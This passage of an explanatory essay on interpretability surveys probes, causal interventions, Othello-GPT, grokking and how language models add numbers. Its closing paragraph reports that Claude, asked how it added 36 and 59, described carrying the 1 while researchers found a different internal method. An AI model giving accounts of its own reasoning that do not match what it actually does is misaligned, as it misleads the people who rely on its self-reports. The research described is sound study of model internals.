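α = σ(h·k / √d), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

where k is a transformed version of the fetched list e, d is the length of h, and the e in the second formula is the usual mathematical constant. The module adds α times another transformed version of the list to the activations. "Michael Jordan" is also the name of a well-known machine-learning researcher, and the table returns the same rows for both men. If the rows mostly concern basketball and the text concerns statistics, z might be −3, which gives a gate of about 0.05 and nearly shuts the entry out. If the text concerns sport and z is 2, the gate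 is about 0.88.

Only a few layers contain the Engram module. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) gives layers 2 and 15 of a 36-layer model as an example.

DeepSeek added Engram's lookup table to a "mixture of experts", a transformer that divides its feed-forward layers into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. Cheng and colleagues kept the total number of weights and the computation per token the same, and varied the table's share of the weights not used for a given token. The model did best when the table held 20–25% of these weights. With about 60%, it did roughly as well as a model with no table, and beyond that it did worse, which suggests that a table can replace some of the network's computation but not most of it.

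In a model with 27 billion weights, the table raised scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 3.4 points. Scores rose by 5.0 points on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, and by 2.4 on a mathematics test. When the model had to find several items hidden in a long text, its score rose from 84.2 to 97.0.

Surprisingly, reasoning improved at least as much as knowledge. Cheng and colleagues explain that an ordinary transformer uses its early layers to reassemble names and set phrases from their tokens, as Pythia's early layers do with "Michael" and "Jordan". The table does this at once, which leaves more layers for everything else. They report that the model's activations support this explanation.

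If DeepSeek's researchers are right, ordinary language models use a good deal of their computation to imitate a lookup table, which supports the retrieval view for names and stock phrases. The same result counts against extending that view to the whole network, because the layers freed by adding a table would help little with reasoning if they only looked things up. The gains are also limited evidence about ordinary models. They come from DeepSeek's own tests, and the table reduced the loss of a 10-billion-weight model by less than 1%. Extra information about nearby words, supplied with little computation, might help a transformer even if its early layers had never worked like a table.

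## What probes and interventions show about internal representations

Researchers examine a network's activations as well as its test scores, which don't show what its layers compute. They use probes to find out what information the activations carry, and causal interventions to test whether the network uses it.

### Linear probes

A linear probe takes a list of activations, h, and calculates a probability for each possible value of some property:

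p = softmax(Ah + b).

The matrix A has one row of weights for each possible value, and b is a list of constants. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For a yes-or-no property, the formula reduces to p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Suppose we want to know whether a network that adds two numbers represents the carry. We record its activations h for thousands of sums and label each sum by whether its last digits produce a carry. We then fit a probe's weights w and bias b by gradient descent, without changing the network's own weights. If w = (4, −1) and b = −2, and a new sum has activations h = (0.9, 0.2), then w·h + b is 1.4, which the probe's sigmoid converts to a 0.80 probability of a carry.

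Even a probe that is nearly always right can mislead us. If the activations only identify the two numbers being added, a probe with enough weights could learn for itself which pairs produce a carry. Or the activations might contain the carry without any later layer using it.

Linear probes are less prone to the first problem because they can only compute a weighted sum. A neuron also starts by computing a weighted sum, so if a linear probe can read a property, a neuron in the next layer could too. A linear probe's success is therefore some evidence for two of Yetman's conditions, that the state carries information and that the system can exploit it.

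### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe learns by itself. They studied probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels, and the word kept that label in every sentence. Because the assignment is random, a probe can only memorise it.

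They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden neurons can memorise nearly any labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo's representations.

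*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can store the control task's random labels. Each label depends only on the word, so activations that identify the word also determine its label. A high score on the control task may therefore partly reflect how clearly the activations identify the word.

Researchers still use control tasks, and now often design them to test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the layers the paper focuses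 on did better than this control.

The input may also give the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares a probe's score R with a "floor", the score that a simple classifier gets from surface features of the input, and a "ceiling", the best score possible from the whole input:

U = (R − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

If the floor is 0.6 and the ceiling is 1, a probe that scores 0.6 has a U of 0 and provides no evidence that the network computed anything. With a floor of 0, the same score gives a U of 0.6.

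### Changing the activations

A causal intervention tests whether a network uses the information a probe detects. Suppose our probe finds a carry when the network adds 36 and 59. We change the activations until the probe no longer finds one, then let the later layers run. If those layers use the carry, the answer should change from 95 to 85. If the answer stays at 95, the network either doesn't use that activation or has another way to get the answer. If it becomes 12, the edit has probably just damaged the computation.

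An answer of 85 would be much better evidence than the probe's accuracy because it would confirm a specific prediction. It would also be direct evidence that the state plays a causal role in the behaviour, as Yetman's condition requires.

### A network that learned Othello

The best-known example of researchers using both methods is the Othello network. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves shows who placed each disc, but to know a disc's current colour we have to follow every later capture.

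Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. It received each game as a list of squares, such as "F5 D6 C5", and learned to predict the next square. It was not given the board or the rules, and nothing in its 60 tokens indicated which squares were neighbours. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

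Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the error rate of about 27% on an untrained copy of the network. Probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7% on the trained network but about 25% on the untrained copy, so they couldn't have computed the board state on their own.

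To test whether the network used this information, they edited the activations x with a step of gradient descent, repeated as needed:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x.

L is the probe's loss measured against a board with one square changed, and α is the step size. The update uses the same method as training, but changes the activations instead of the weights. The researchers edited several layers in succession because later layers would otherwise get information about the old board from unedited activations.

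Suppose a row contains an empty square, a white disc and a black disc, in that order. Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If the researchers change the white disc to black in the activations, the row no longer makes that move legal, and the network should stop predicting it unless another line makes it legal.

They tested 1,000 such edits. If the altered board had N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. Judged against the altered board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it.

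Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game could reach, and on these the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is hard to explain as retrieval of stored games, since no stored game leads to such a board. It is also good evidence that the internal board meets Yetman's robustness condition, as is the network's success in the quarter of the game tree that the researchers withheld from training. There is therefore a strong case that Othello-GPT's internal board meets all four of his conditions.

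### "Mine" and "yours"

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explained why linear probes of Othello-GPT had failed. The model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. Linear probes classified squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" with up to 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for "black", "white" or "empty".

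Let m be 1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. A linear probe can read m but can't multiply it by t, so recovering the colour takes a probe with a hidden layer. The first linear probes failed because they were trained to predict colour. The network instead represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, which makes sense for a game in which both players follow the same rules.

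Nanda and colleagues then edited the board by adding a multiple of the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc. The success of this simpler edit makes it less likely that the earlier result depended on a peculiarity of a complicated probe.

Garg found a similar difference between the two sets of labels. A classifier based on who had placed each disc, without accounting for captures, identified black, white and empty squares with 80% accuracy. The linear probe for those labels scored only 74%, so its accuracy is not evidence that the network tracks captures. For "mine", "yours" and "empty", the classifier scored 81% and the linear probe 99%.

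The internal board doesn't explain everything Othello-GPT does. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the whole board correctly. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may often be enough to predict them. But edits to the internal board still changed the network's predictions in the second half of games, so Nanda and colleagues suggest that it uses several circuits at once.

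### How Othello-GPT computes the board

Lin and colleagues (2024), whom Goldstein and Levinstein cite, looked for the procedure that produces the network's record of the board. They found many rules that each cover a small area. For example, when a player moves to A4 and B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule shifts the record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is often right, but if B4 or C4 is actually "mine", the network takes longer to reach the correct answer because later layers have to outweigh the mistake.

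The network seems to find legal moves in a similar way. Any of 1,036 patterns of discs along a line can make a move legal. Lin and colleagues found neurons in three of the middle layers that together detected about three-quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. Switching off such a neuron usually made the corresponding move slightly less likely and hardly affected other moves. Other neurons responded mainly to how many moves had passed, which helps predict legal moves because the corners are rarely playable early in the game.

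Lin and colleagues' best guess was that the whole procedure is a bag of heuristics, though they couldn't rule out that the network also uses a single compact algorithm. The network's rare illegal moves fit their guess, since a short program that followed the rules would never make one.

Othello-GPT could hardly update the board one move at a time, as a person does, because that can take 60 steps and the network has only eight layers. It has to make many checks at the same time. An ordinary Othello program rewritten to run in parallel would also look like a large collection of local checks, even though a few lines of code could describe them all. So finding many local rules in a network doesn't show whether it has learned something general. We also need to know whether the rules share a pattern and how completely they cover the game.

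*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the work with several other language models, using both championship games and random ones. It concludes that these models also learn the layout of the board, so the original result doesn't seem to depend on one particular network. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the board has only 64 squares and the moves determine the state of each one exactly.

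### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the real world in Meta's Llama 2 models. They ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through each model, recorded the activations at the last token of each name and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. The probe's weights W minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where A holds the activations, Y holds the true coordinates and λ penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual places.

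For the 70-billion-weight model, the probe achieved an R² of 0.91 on places it hadn't trained on, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. A probe with a hidden layer did only slightly better, at 0.93. Probes for the year a historical figure died reached 0.84, but probes for places within New York City reached only 0.36.

The probe itself might turn the model's information into a map. Suppose the model has one feature for "in France", another for "in Japan" and so on. A probe could then learn the coordinates of each country and place every city near the middle of the right one. The model would represent which country a city is in, but not where the countries are.

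Gurnee and Tegmark tested this possibility by removing all the places in one country from the probe's training data. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself, so random guessing scores 50%. For the largest model, leaving out a country raised the error from 7% to 16%. The probe often placed the missing country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong distance. They call this weak evidence that the model itself represents space, because the model could still use features for regions that cross borders.

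Garg checked how much the names give away. A classifier that saw only short strings of letters from each name reached an R² of 0.61 for the world map. The largest model's probe therefore covered about 77% of the distance between the floor and a perfect score:

(0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) ≈ 0.77.

For New York City, the floor was 0.33 and the best probe scored 0.36, so the probe's result could come almost entirely from borough names and numbers in the text. This leaves little evidence for a city map, though the evidence for a world map still holds.

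Gurnee and Tegmark's interventions were less thorough than those on Othello-GPT. In the 7-billion-weight model, they found a neuron whose activation tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. They held this neuron at different values on prompts saying that a work "was written in 19". In all three examples they show, this changed the decade to which the model gave the highest probability. They also set a location-tracking neuron to zero. The phrases where loss increased most included "one of the tallest active volcanoes in", where the next word was "Europe".

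These interventions suggest that individual neurons affect what the model writes about places and dates. But nobody changed a city's coordinates and checked whether the model changed its answers about the city's distance from other cities, its climate and its time zone. The probes show that the information is accessible, but the evidence that it plays a causal role concerns a few neurons, and the evidence for robust behaviour is weaker still. It is also unclear whether such coordinates form a consistent map.

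### Counting characters to the end of a line

In 2025 Anthropic published a more detailed study of a smaller skill. Many documents have lines of fixed width, and a model continuing one has to decide where to start a new line. If the width is 80 characters and the current line has 74, there is room for a space and "lamp" but not for a space and "carpet". The model receives tokens, with no count of the characters in them.

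*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break and represents the total as a position along a curve in activation space. Nearby counts have similar activations, but the curve bends through several dimensions, so counts further apart are easy to distinguish. A single activation that grew with the count would work less well, because its values for 42 and 43 would be almost the same.

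Attention heads then compare the count with the line's width. In a simplified example, each count is a point on a circle, 3 degrees further round for each character, and the width is a point on a matching circle. A head that rotates the count by 18 degrees, or six characters, makes the two points line up exactly when six characters remain. Their dot product, which determines how strongly the head attends, is then 1, its maximum. If 20 characters remain, the points are 42 degrees apart and the dot product is 0.74. If 40 remain, it is −0.21. Several heads with different rotations can together give a good estimate of the remaining space, which the model compares with the length of the next word.

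Gurnee and colleagues confirmed with causal interventions that the model uses these activations to place line breaks. They also found "visual illusions", strings of characters that disrupt the count. One is "@@", which marks the start of a section in some code listings. When it appears in ordinary prose, some heads attend to it instead of to the last line break, so the model miscounts its position in the line.

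The illusions help confirm the explanation, because a mechanism that uses attention to find the start of a line should be open to distraction. They also show that the behaviour is not fully robust, though Yetman's definition doesn't require it to succeed every time.

This skill combines lookup with calculation. No rule gives a token's length from its number in the vocabulary, so the model must have memorised the lengths. Adding them up and comparing the total with the width is a general procedure that works for sentences nobody has written before.

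### Sparse autoencoders

The line-break study used dictionary learning as well as probes. A probe needs labels, so it can only find properties that researchers thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder can suggest others. In a simple version, it turns the activations x into a longer list of features, f, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

f = max(0, Wx + b) and x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Each dᵢ is the direction in activation space that belongs to one feature. Training minimises

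‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ).

The first part rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. Researchers then infer what each feature represents from the text that activates it, and test that interpretation by changing the feature's value.

The method can split a continuous representation into separate features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the activations that represent character counts form a smooth curve, which one family of features divides into sections. Each feature responds to a limited range of counts, like the "place cells" in an animal's brain that respond to particular locations. If we saw only the features, we might think the model had a table with one entry per range.

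Automatically generated feature labels can also be unreliable. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the study on models with publicly available weights. Sparse autoencoders again recovered features for positions along the line, but the labels often missed the features' role in counting. A label based on the text that activates a feature may describe the text's topic and overlook what the feature does.

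An autoencoder also leaves some of x out, and the missing part may affect the network's behaviour. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. The resulting features scored about as well on standard automatic tests of interpretability as features from trained transformers. An interpretable feature is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned anything, unless changing the feature also changes the output in the predicted way.

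### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They introduced the "Jacobian lens", which finds the concepts that a model's activations are "poised to verbalize", in the phrase that MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) quotes. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change for a small change in each input. In outline, the lens gives each word w a score

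s(w) = g(w)·h,

where h is the current list of activations and g(w) measures how much changes to those activations tend to raise the score of w in later output, averaged over many contexts.

The formula resembles a linear probe, but its weights come from the model's derivatives instead of labelled examples. This kind of lens can't learn a labelling task by itself, so it avoids the problem that control tasks address. It also picks out only directions that affect the output, at least on average.

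If researchers choose directions for their influence on words, it is less surprising that changes along those directions influence words. A more informative test is whether one representation serves several purposes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of France. Once the concept is active in the J-space, the set of representations that the lens finds, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. A table of separate question-and-answer pairs would work without such a shared entry.

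The researchers also prevented Claude from using the J-space. According to Anthropic, the model could still converse fluently, use correct grammar and recall simple facts, but it lost more demanding abilities, such as deliberate reasoning. This fits the view that one network contains different mechanisms for different tasks. Merullo and colleagues similarly removed most of a model's recitation while leaving its logical reasoning intact.

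Selective damage is harder to interpret than a precise edit because demanding tasks may be easier to disrupt in general. To check this, researchers would need to remove the same amount of other activity and measure how much performance on those tasks drops. The lens is also limited to concepts that a model can express as words, so it would probably miss a representation like the curve that tracks the length of a line. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the J-space as lying in a band of intermediate layers, so it is only one part of what the network computes.

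### Interpretability illusions

An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that an edit can change a network's output by switching on a part that is normally idle. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 1 when a sum has a carry and −1 when it doesn't, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every ordinary input, but if it became 1, later layers would add ten to the answer.

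A probe that adds the two activations together detects the carry perfectly. If we take a sum that has no carry and move its activations along the direction (1, 1) until the probe detects one, they change from (−1, 0) to (0, 1) and the answer rises by ten. The probe and the intervention both succeed, yet the network never uses the carry on ordinary inputs.

Researchers can guard against this by tracing how a network produces and reads the activation they have edited. Nanda and colleagues did part of this tracing for empty squares in Othello. They found that attention heads in the first layer carry information about which squares have been played, and that this signal points nearly opposite to the probe's "empty" direction. The network therefore writes to that direction itself during ordinary play.

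Simplifying a network to understand it can also mislead researchers about how it behaves on new kinds of input. In 2023 Dan Friedman and colleagues trained transformers on tasks such as matching opening and closing brackets, then replaced some of their internal states with simpler versions, for instance by keeping only the most important dimensions. The simplified networks closely matched the originals on inputs like the training data, but less closely on inputs with new structures, such as deeper nesting. The original network sometimes generalised where the simplified one failed, though sometimes the simplified one did better.

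A simple description can make a network look more or less general than it is. For example, "carrying" could perfectly describe a network's bag of heuristics on numbers from 0 to 99 but not on 136 + 59.

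## How networks add numbers

Arithmetic is the clearest test of these views because researchers know every right answer in advance, and a table, a bag of heuristics and a general rule would each look different inside a network. For some small networks that only add, researchers have worked out the whole method and written it as formulas. Language models are harder to interpret, and three groups have given different descriptions of how they add two-digit numbers.

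### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the gaps in mathematical tables, such as a multiplication table with half its cells blank. The arithmetic was modular, meaning that only the remainder after division by a fixed number counts, as on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 12 comes after 11.

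Power and colleagues trained a network to do division modulo 97, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. The network trained on half of the possible equations and got nearly all of them right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it improved very little until about step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to get nearly all of them right. The researchers named this delayed generalisation "grokking".

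The network behaved like an exact lookup table for most of that time, but by the end it was filling in cells it had not been trained on, which a lookup table cannot do.

Not every network goes from memorising to generalising. A network trained on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 memorised its training equations but still hadn't generalised after 100,000 steps, even with 95% of the equations to learn from. The same design and training method can therefore produce a lookup table for one operation and a general method for another, though longer training might have changed the result.

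Beckmann and Queloz treat grokking as a sign that training can produce something beyond word statistics. They point out that a network's internal complexity falls just as it begins to generalise, as we'd expect if it were replacing many memorised examples with something simpler.

The delay is weaker evidence than the simplification. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking in networks that learned from images, text and molecules, and eliminated it in networks that learned arithmetic. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, even found it in linear regression, which only fits a weighted sum to the data. We can't infer what a network has learned from a late jump in accuracy, so researchers had to examine the method it uses after the jump.

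### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. They trained it on a random 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) ordered pairs, or about 3,830. The network soon got all of these right, and after about 10,000 passes through the training data it also got nearly all the others right.

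The researchers found that the network adds a and b as follows:

1. It turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. This places the 113 numbers at equal intervals around a circle, in an order that depends on k.
2. It finds the position of the sum on the same circle, using two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

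   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. It gives each possible answer c the score

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

A cosine is never more than 1, and this one equals 1 only when c is the right answer. The network needs no separate step for totals of 113 or more, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

It does this for five values of k at once: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Take 60 + 80 = 140, which is 27 modulo 113. With k = 14, neighbouring numbers are 14 × 360 / 113 ≈ 44.6 degrees apart. Leaving out full turns, 60 lies at 156.1 degrees and 80 at 328.1 degrees, so the identities give

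cos(w(a + b)) = (−0.914)(0.849) − (0.405)(−0.528) ≈ −0.56

sin(w(a + b)) = (0.405)(0.849) + (−0.914)(−0.528) ≈ 0.83.

That point lies at 124.2 degrees, which is the position of 27.

On this circle 27 scores 1, but 35 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 44.6 degrees make almost a full turn. A small error could change the answer from 27 to 35. The other circles prevent this. With k = 35, for example, 27 and 35 lie almost opposite each other, and 35 scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, 27 gets a total of 5 and 35 gets about 1.4.

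Several interventions confirmed that the network works this way. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's output, its loss rose sharply. When they removed everything except those five, its loss fell by 70%. The activations of 433 of the 512 neurons also closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3% and didn't change the accuracy.

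Few claims about the inside of a network have this much support. The method also extends beyond text-like input. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image generator trained to add numbers given as pictures uses the same kind of identities.

The network generalizes only narrowly, though. It has one token for each number from 0 to 112, so it cannot take 113 as input. It has learned a rule for completing one table, but a child who can add numbers of any length has learned much more.

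### From table to rule

Nanda and colleagues could use the formula to track the rule as it developed during training. At each stage, they removed the five frequencies from the output and measured the loss on the training pairs. The loss should rise sharply if the network uses the circles, but hardly change if it has memorised the answers.

For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the sums it was trained on. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, removing the frequencies harmed its performance more and more, so the network was already shifting to the circles for the sums it had memorised. Its performance on new sums barely changed until passes 9,400 to 14,000, when it improved suddenly as the network lost what it had memorised.

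For thousands of passes, the network contained both a table and a rule, but the table kept the rule from showing in the test scores. Merullo and colleagues found something similar in their image classifier, where memorised false labels overrode features that could recognise the pictures.

The network loses the table because of weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A weight persists only if it keeps reducing the loss. Once the circles give the right answers, the weights that store individual sums are redundant, and the circles produce those answers with smaller weights overall. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) similarly analyses grokking as competition between a family of circuits that memorise and a family that generalise.

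Unlike a rule, a table grows with every training pair, so we'd expect more data to favour the rule. Power and colleagues found that networks generalised sooner with more data, and Nanda and colleagues found that the delay disappeared with enough data. Networks don't always need weight decay to generalise. Power and colleagues' division network generalised without it, although Nanda and colleagues' networks never did without it or some similar constraint.

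### The pizza method

Even a network that arranges numbers in a circle may not add them in the way just described. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59 and found that they used two methods. They call the method above the "clock". It requires multiplying a value for a by a value for b, which a transformer's attention can do. When they fixed the attention to weight every position equally, the network learned a method that doesn't require this multiplication.

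This "pizza" method takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The part in the second pair of brackets depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. On a clock face, 12 + 1, 11 + 2 and 6 + 7 all make 1, and their midpoints lie on the line from halfway between 12 and 1 to halfway between 6 and 7. The network then only needs to identify which line the midpoint is on, or which slice of the pizza it falls in.

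The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The formula for the scores shows the same weakness:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite points on the circle. The clock's formula has no such factor, so Zhong and colleagues could tell the two methods apart. When they isolated one circle in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its outputs, and the clock formula explained 75%. The network got a third of all sums right with one circle and 91% with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

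Zhong and colleagues also found many networks that used neither method. By their rather strict criterion, only about a third of the one-layer transformers and 6–12% of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in circles. Networks without circles could still reach perfect accuracy on new sums, so they can't have relied on a table of the training pairs. The researchers left most of these solutions unexplained. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that the solutions share one algorithm at a more abstract level.

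A method can also look irregular when researchers examine it with the wrong tool. When transformers learned to multiply modulo a prime number, their activations seemed to involve every frequency, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the network was turning multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. The network orders the numbers by exponent and adds the exponents on a circle. With the numbers in that order, its activations involve only a few frequencies.

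### A bag of heuristics

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. Nikankin and colleagues studied four of them, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion weights. They asked the models arithmetic questions that had two numbers between 0 and 300 and a single-token answer.

In each layer from the middle of Llama 3 8B onwards, about 200 neurons (1.5% of the layer) were enough to produce the right answers. For each of the four basic operations, the researchers could match 91% of these neurons to a simple pattern. Some neurons respond when a number or the answer is in a certain range, and others when it leaves a particular remainder, such as being even. Others respond when particular digits appear, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place, or when the two numbers are equal. A neuron counted as a match if at least 60% of the questions that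 most activated it fitted the pattern, so many of the patterns are only approximate.

If the labels on these neurons are right, switching off the neurons for a pattern should mainly affect questions that fit it. When the researchers did this, accuracy on those questions fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other questions. The drop was only partial because several other rules still supported the right answer. When the researchers switched off neurons for all the patterns that a question fitted, 25 neurons per layer were enough to bring the accuracy of another model, Pythia 6.9B, close to zero.

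Nikankin and colleagues also examined why Llama 3 8B makes mistakes. When it got a question wrong, its rules gave the correct answer slightly less total support than when it got one right, even though more rules applied, on average, to the questions it got wrong.

The researchers found no sign of grokking in Pythia. Its rules accumulated gradually, and they were already its main method at the earliest stage examined, when it could first do arithmetic well. It doesn't seem to have had a working memorised table before then.

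### A helix of numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia 6.9B got 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0%.

In GPT-J's activations, they found that a number a is close to a combination of nine values: a itself, and the pair

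cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each pair is a position on a circle that repeats every T numbers. A circle combined with a straight line makes a spiral, so they call the whole arrangement a helix.

The circle with T = 10 records only a number's last digit. For 36 + 59, it puts 36 at 216 degrees and 59 at 324 degrees, which add up to a full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. On the circle with T = 100, the two angles add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95. That circle alone would identify the answer if the model could read it perfectly, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart. The circles with smaller T make it much easier to distinguish 95 from 94 or 96.

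To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the model a sum with the wrong first number and replaced its activations for that number with the helix's nine-value description of the right one. At the most effective layer, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.2. The model's own activations for the right number raised it by 8.3, and the best nine-value summary from a standard statistical method raised it by 6.1. A smooth curve without circles raised it by only 3.1. The helix worked less well for some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the model's representation of a number probably includes more than the helix.

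"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that GPT-J adds with the clock method. In this account, attention heads bring the helices for a and b to the last position in the text, the feed-forward layers turn them into a helix for a + b, and later layers read the answer from it. At some layers, a helix for a + b fit the activations at that position very well.

### Two paths to 95

In Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model computes a single sum, 36 + 59. They found that it splits the problem between two paths. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other works out its last digit exactly. The second path includes what they call "lookup table" features. One of these responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it makes answers ending in 5 more likely.

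A rough size and an exact last digit are together enough to identify 95, so neither path needs to carry a 1. Overlapping rules in a bag of heuristics narrow down an answer in the same way.

The same lookup features were also active in texts that don't look like sums, such as references to journals, where the model can work out the year of a volume by adding its number to the year the journal began. So when the model looks up the entry for 6 and 9, it retrieves a reusable fact about digits rather than a stored copy of "36 + 59 = 95".

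The method traces a simplified copy of the model and takes the original's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain how the model selects the numbers to combine.

### Do the three accounts conflict?

These accounts differ largely in the level they describe. The helix describes how the activations encode numbers, while the heuristics describe what single neurons do with that encoding. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 responds to one position on the circle with T = 10. A neuron that responds to answers in the nineties can use the straight line and the circle with T = 100. Claude's two paths, found with a third method in a different model, appear to separate last digits from size in the same way.

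Researchers still disagree about whether one formula covers most of the computation. Nikankin and colleagues think circular features are only part of a more complicated mechanism, while Kantamneni and Tegmark think the clock method explains addition. The evidence for the helix is stronger than the evidence for the clock. A helix for a + b shows that the model has computed the sum in that form, but the model could have produced that helix with hundreds of separate rules instead of the clock method. Zhong and colleagues' networks started from circular features and reached the right answers by two different methods.

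Researchers might also mistake a simple formula for a bag of heuristics, just as multiplication looked irregular until they put the numbers in the right order. It would help to test which account better predicts a model's errors. GPT-J gets about a fifth of the two-digit sums wrong, but Kantamneni and Tegmark ran their replacement tests only on sums it gets right.

On either account, these models add in a way that is more general than a lookup table but less general than the carrying method taught in school. GPT-J's encoding changes abruptly at 100, so the helix for two-digit numbers doesn't simply continue into larger ones. Nikankin and colleagues point out that reading whole numbers as single tokens also makes it hard to work digit by digit. A model that receives each digit separately might learn something closer to carrying.

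### The model's own explanation

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the 1, but they had found a different method inside the model.

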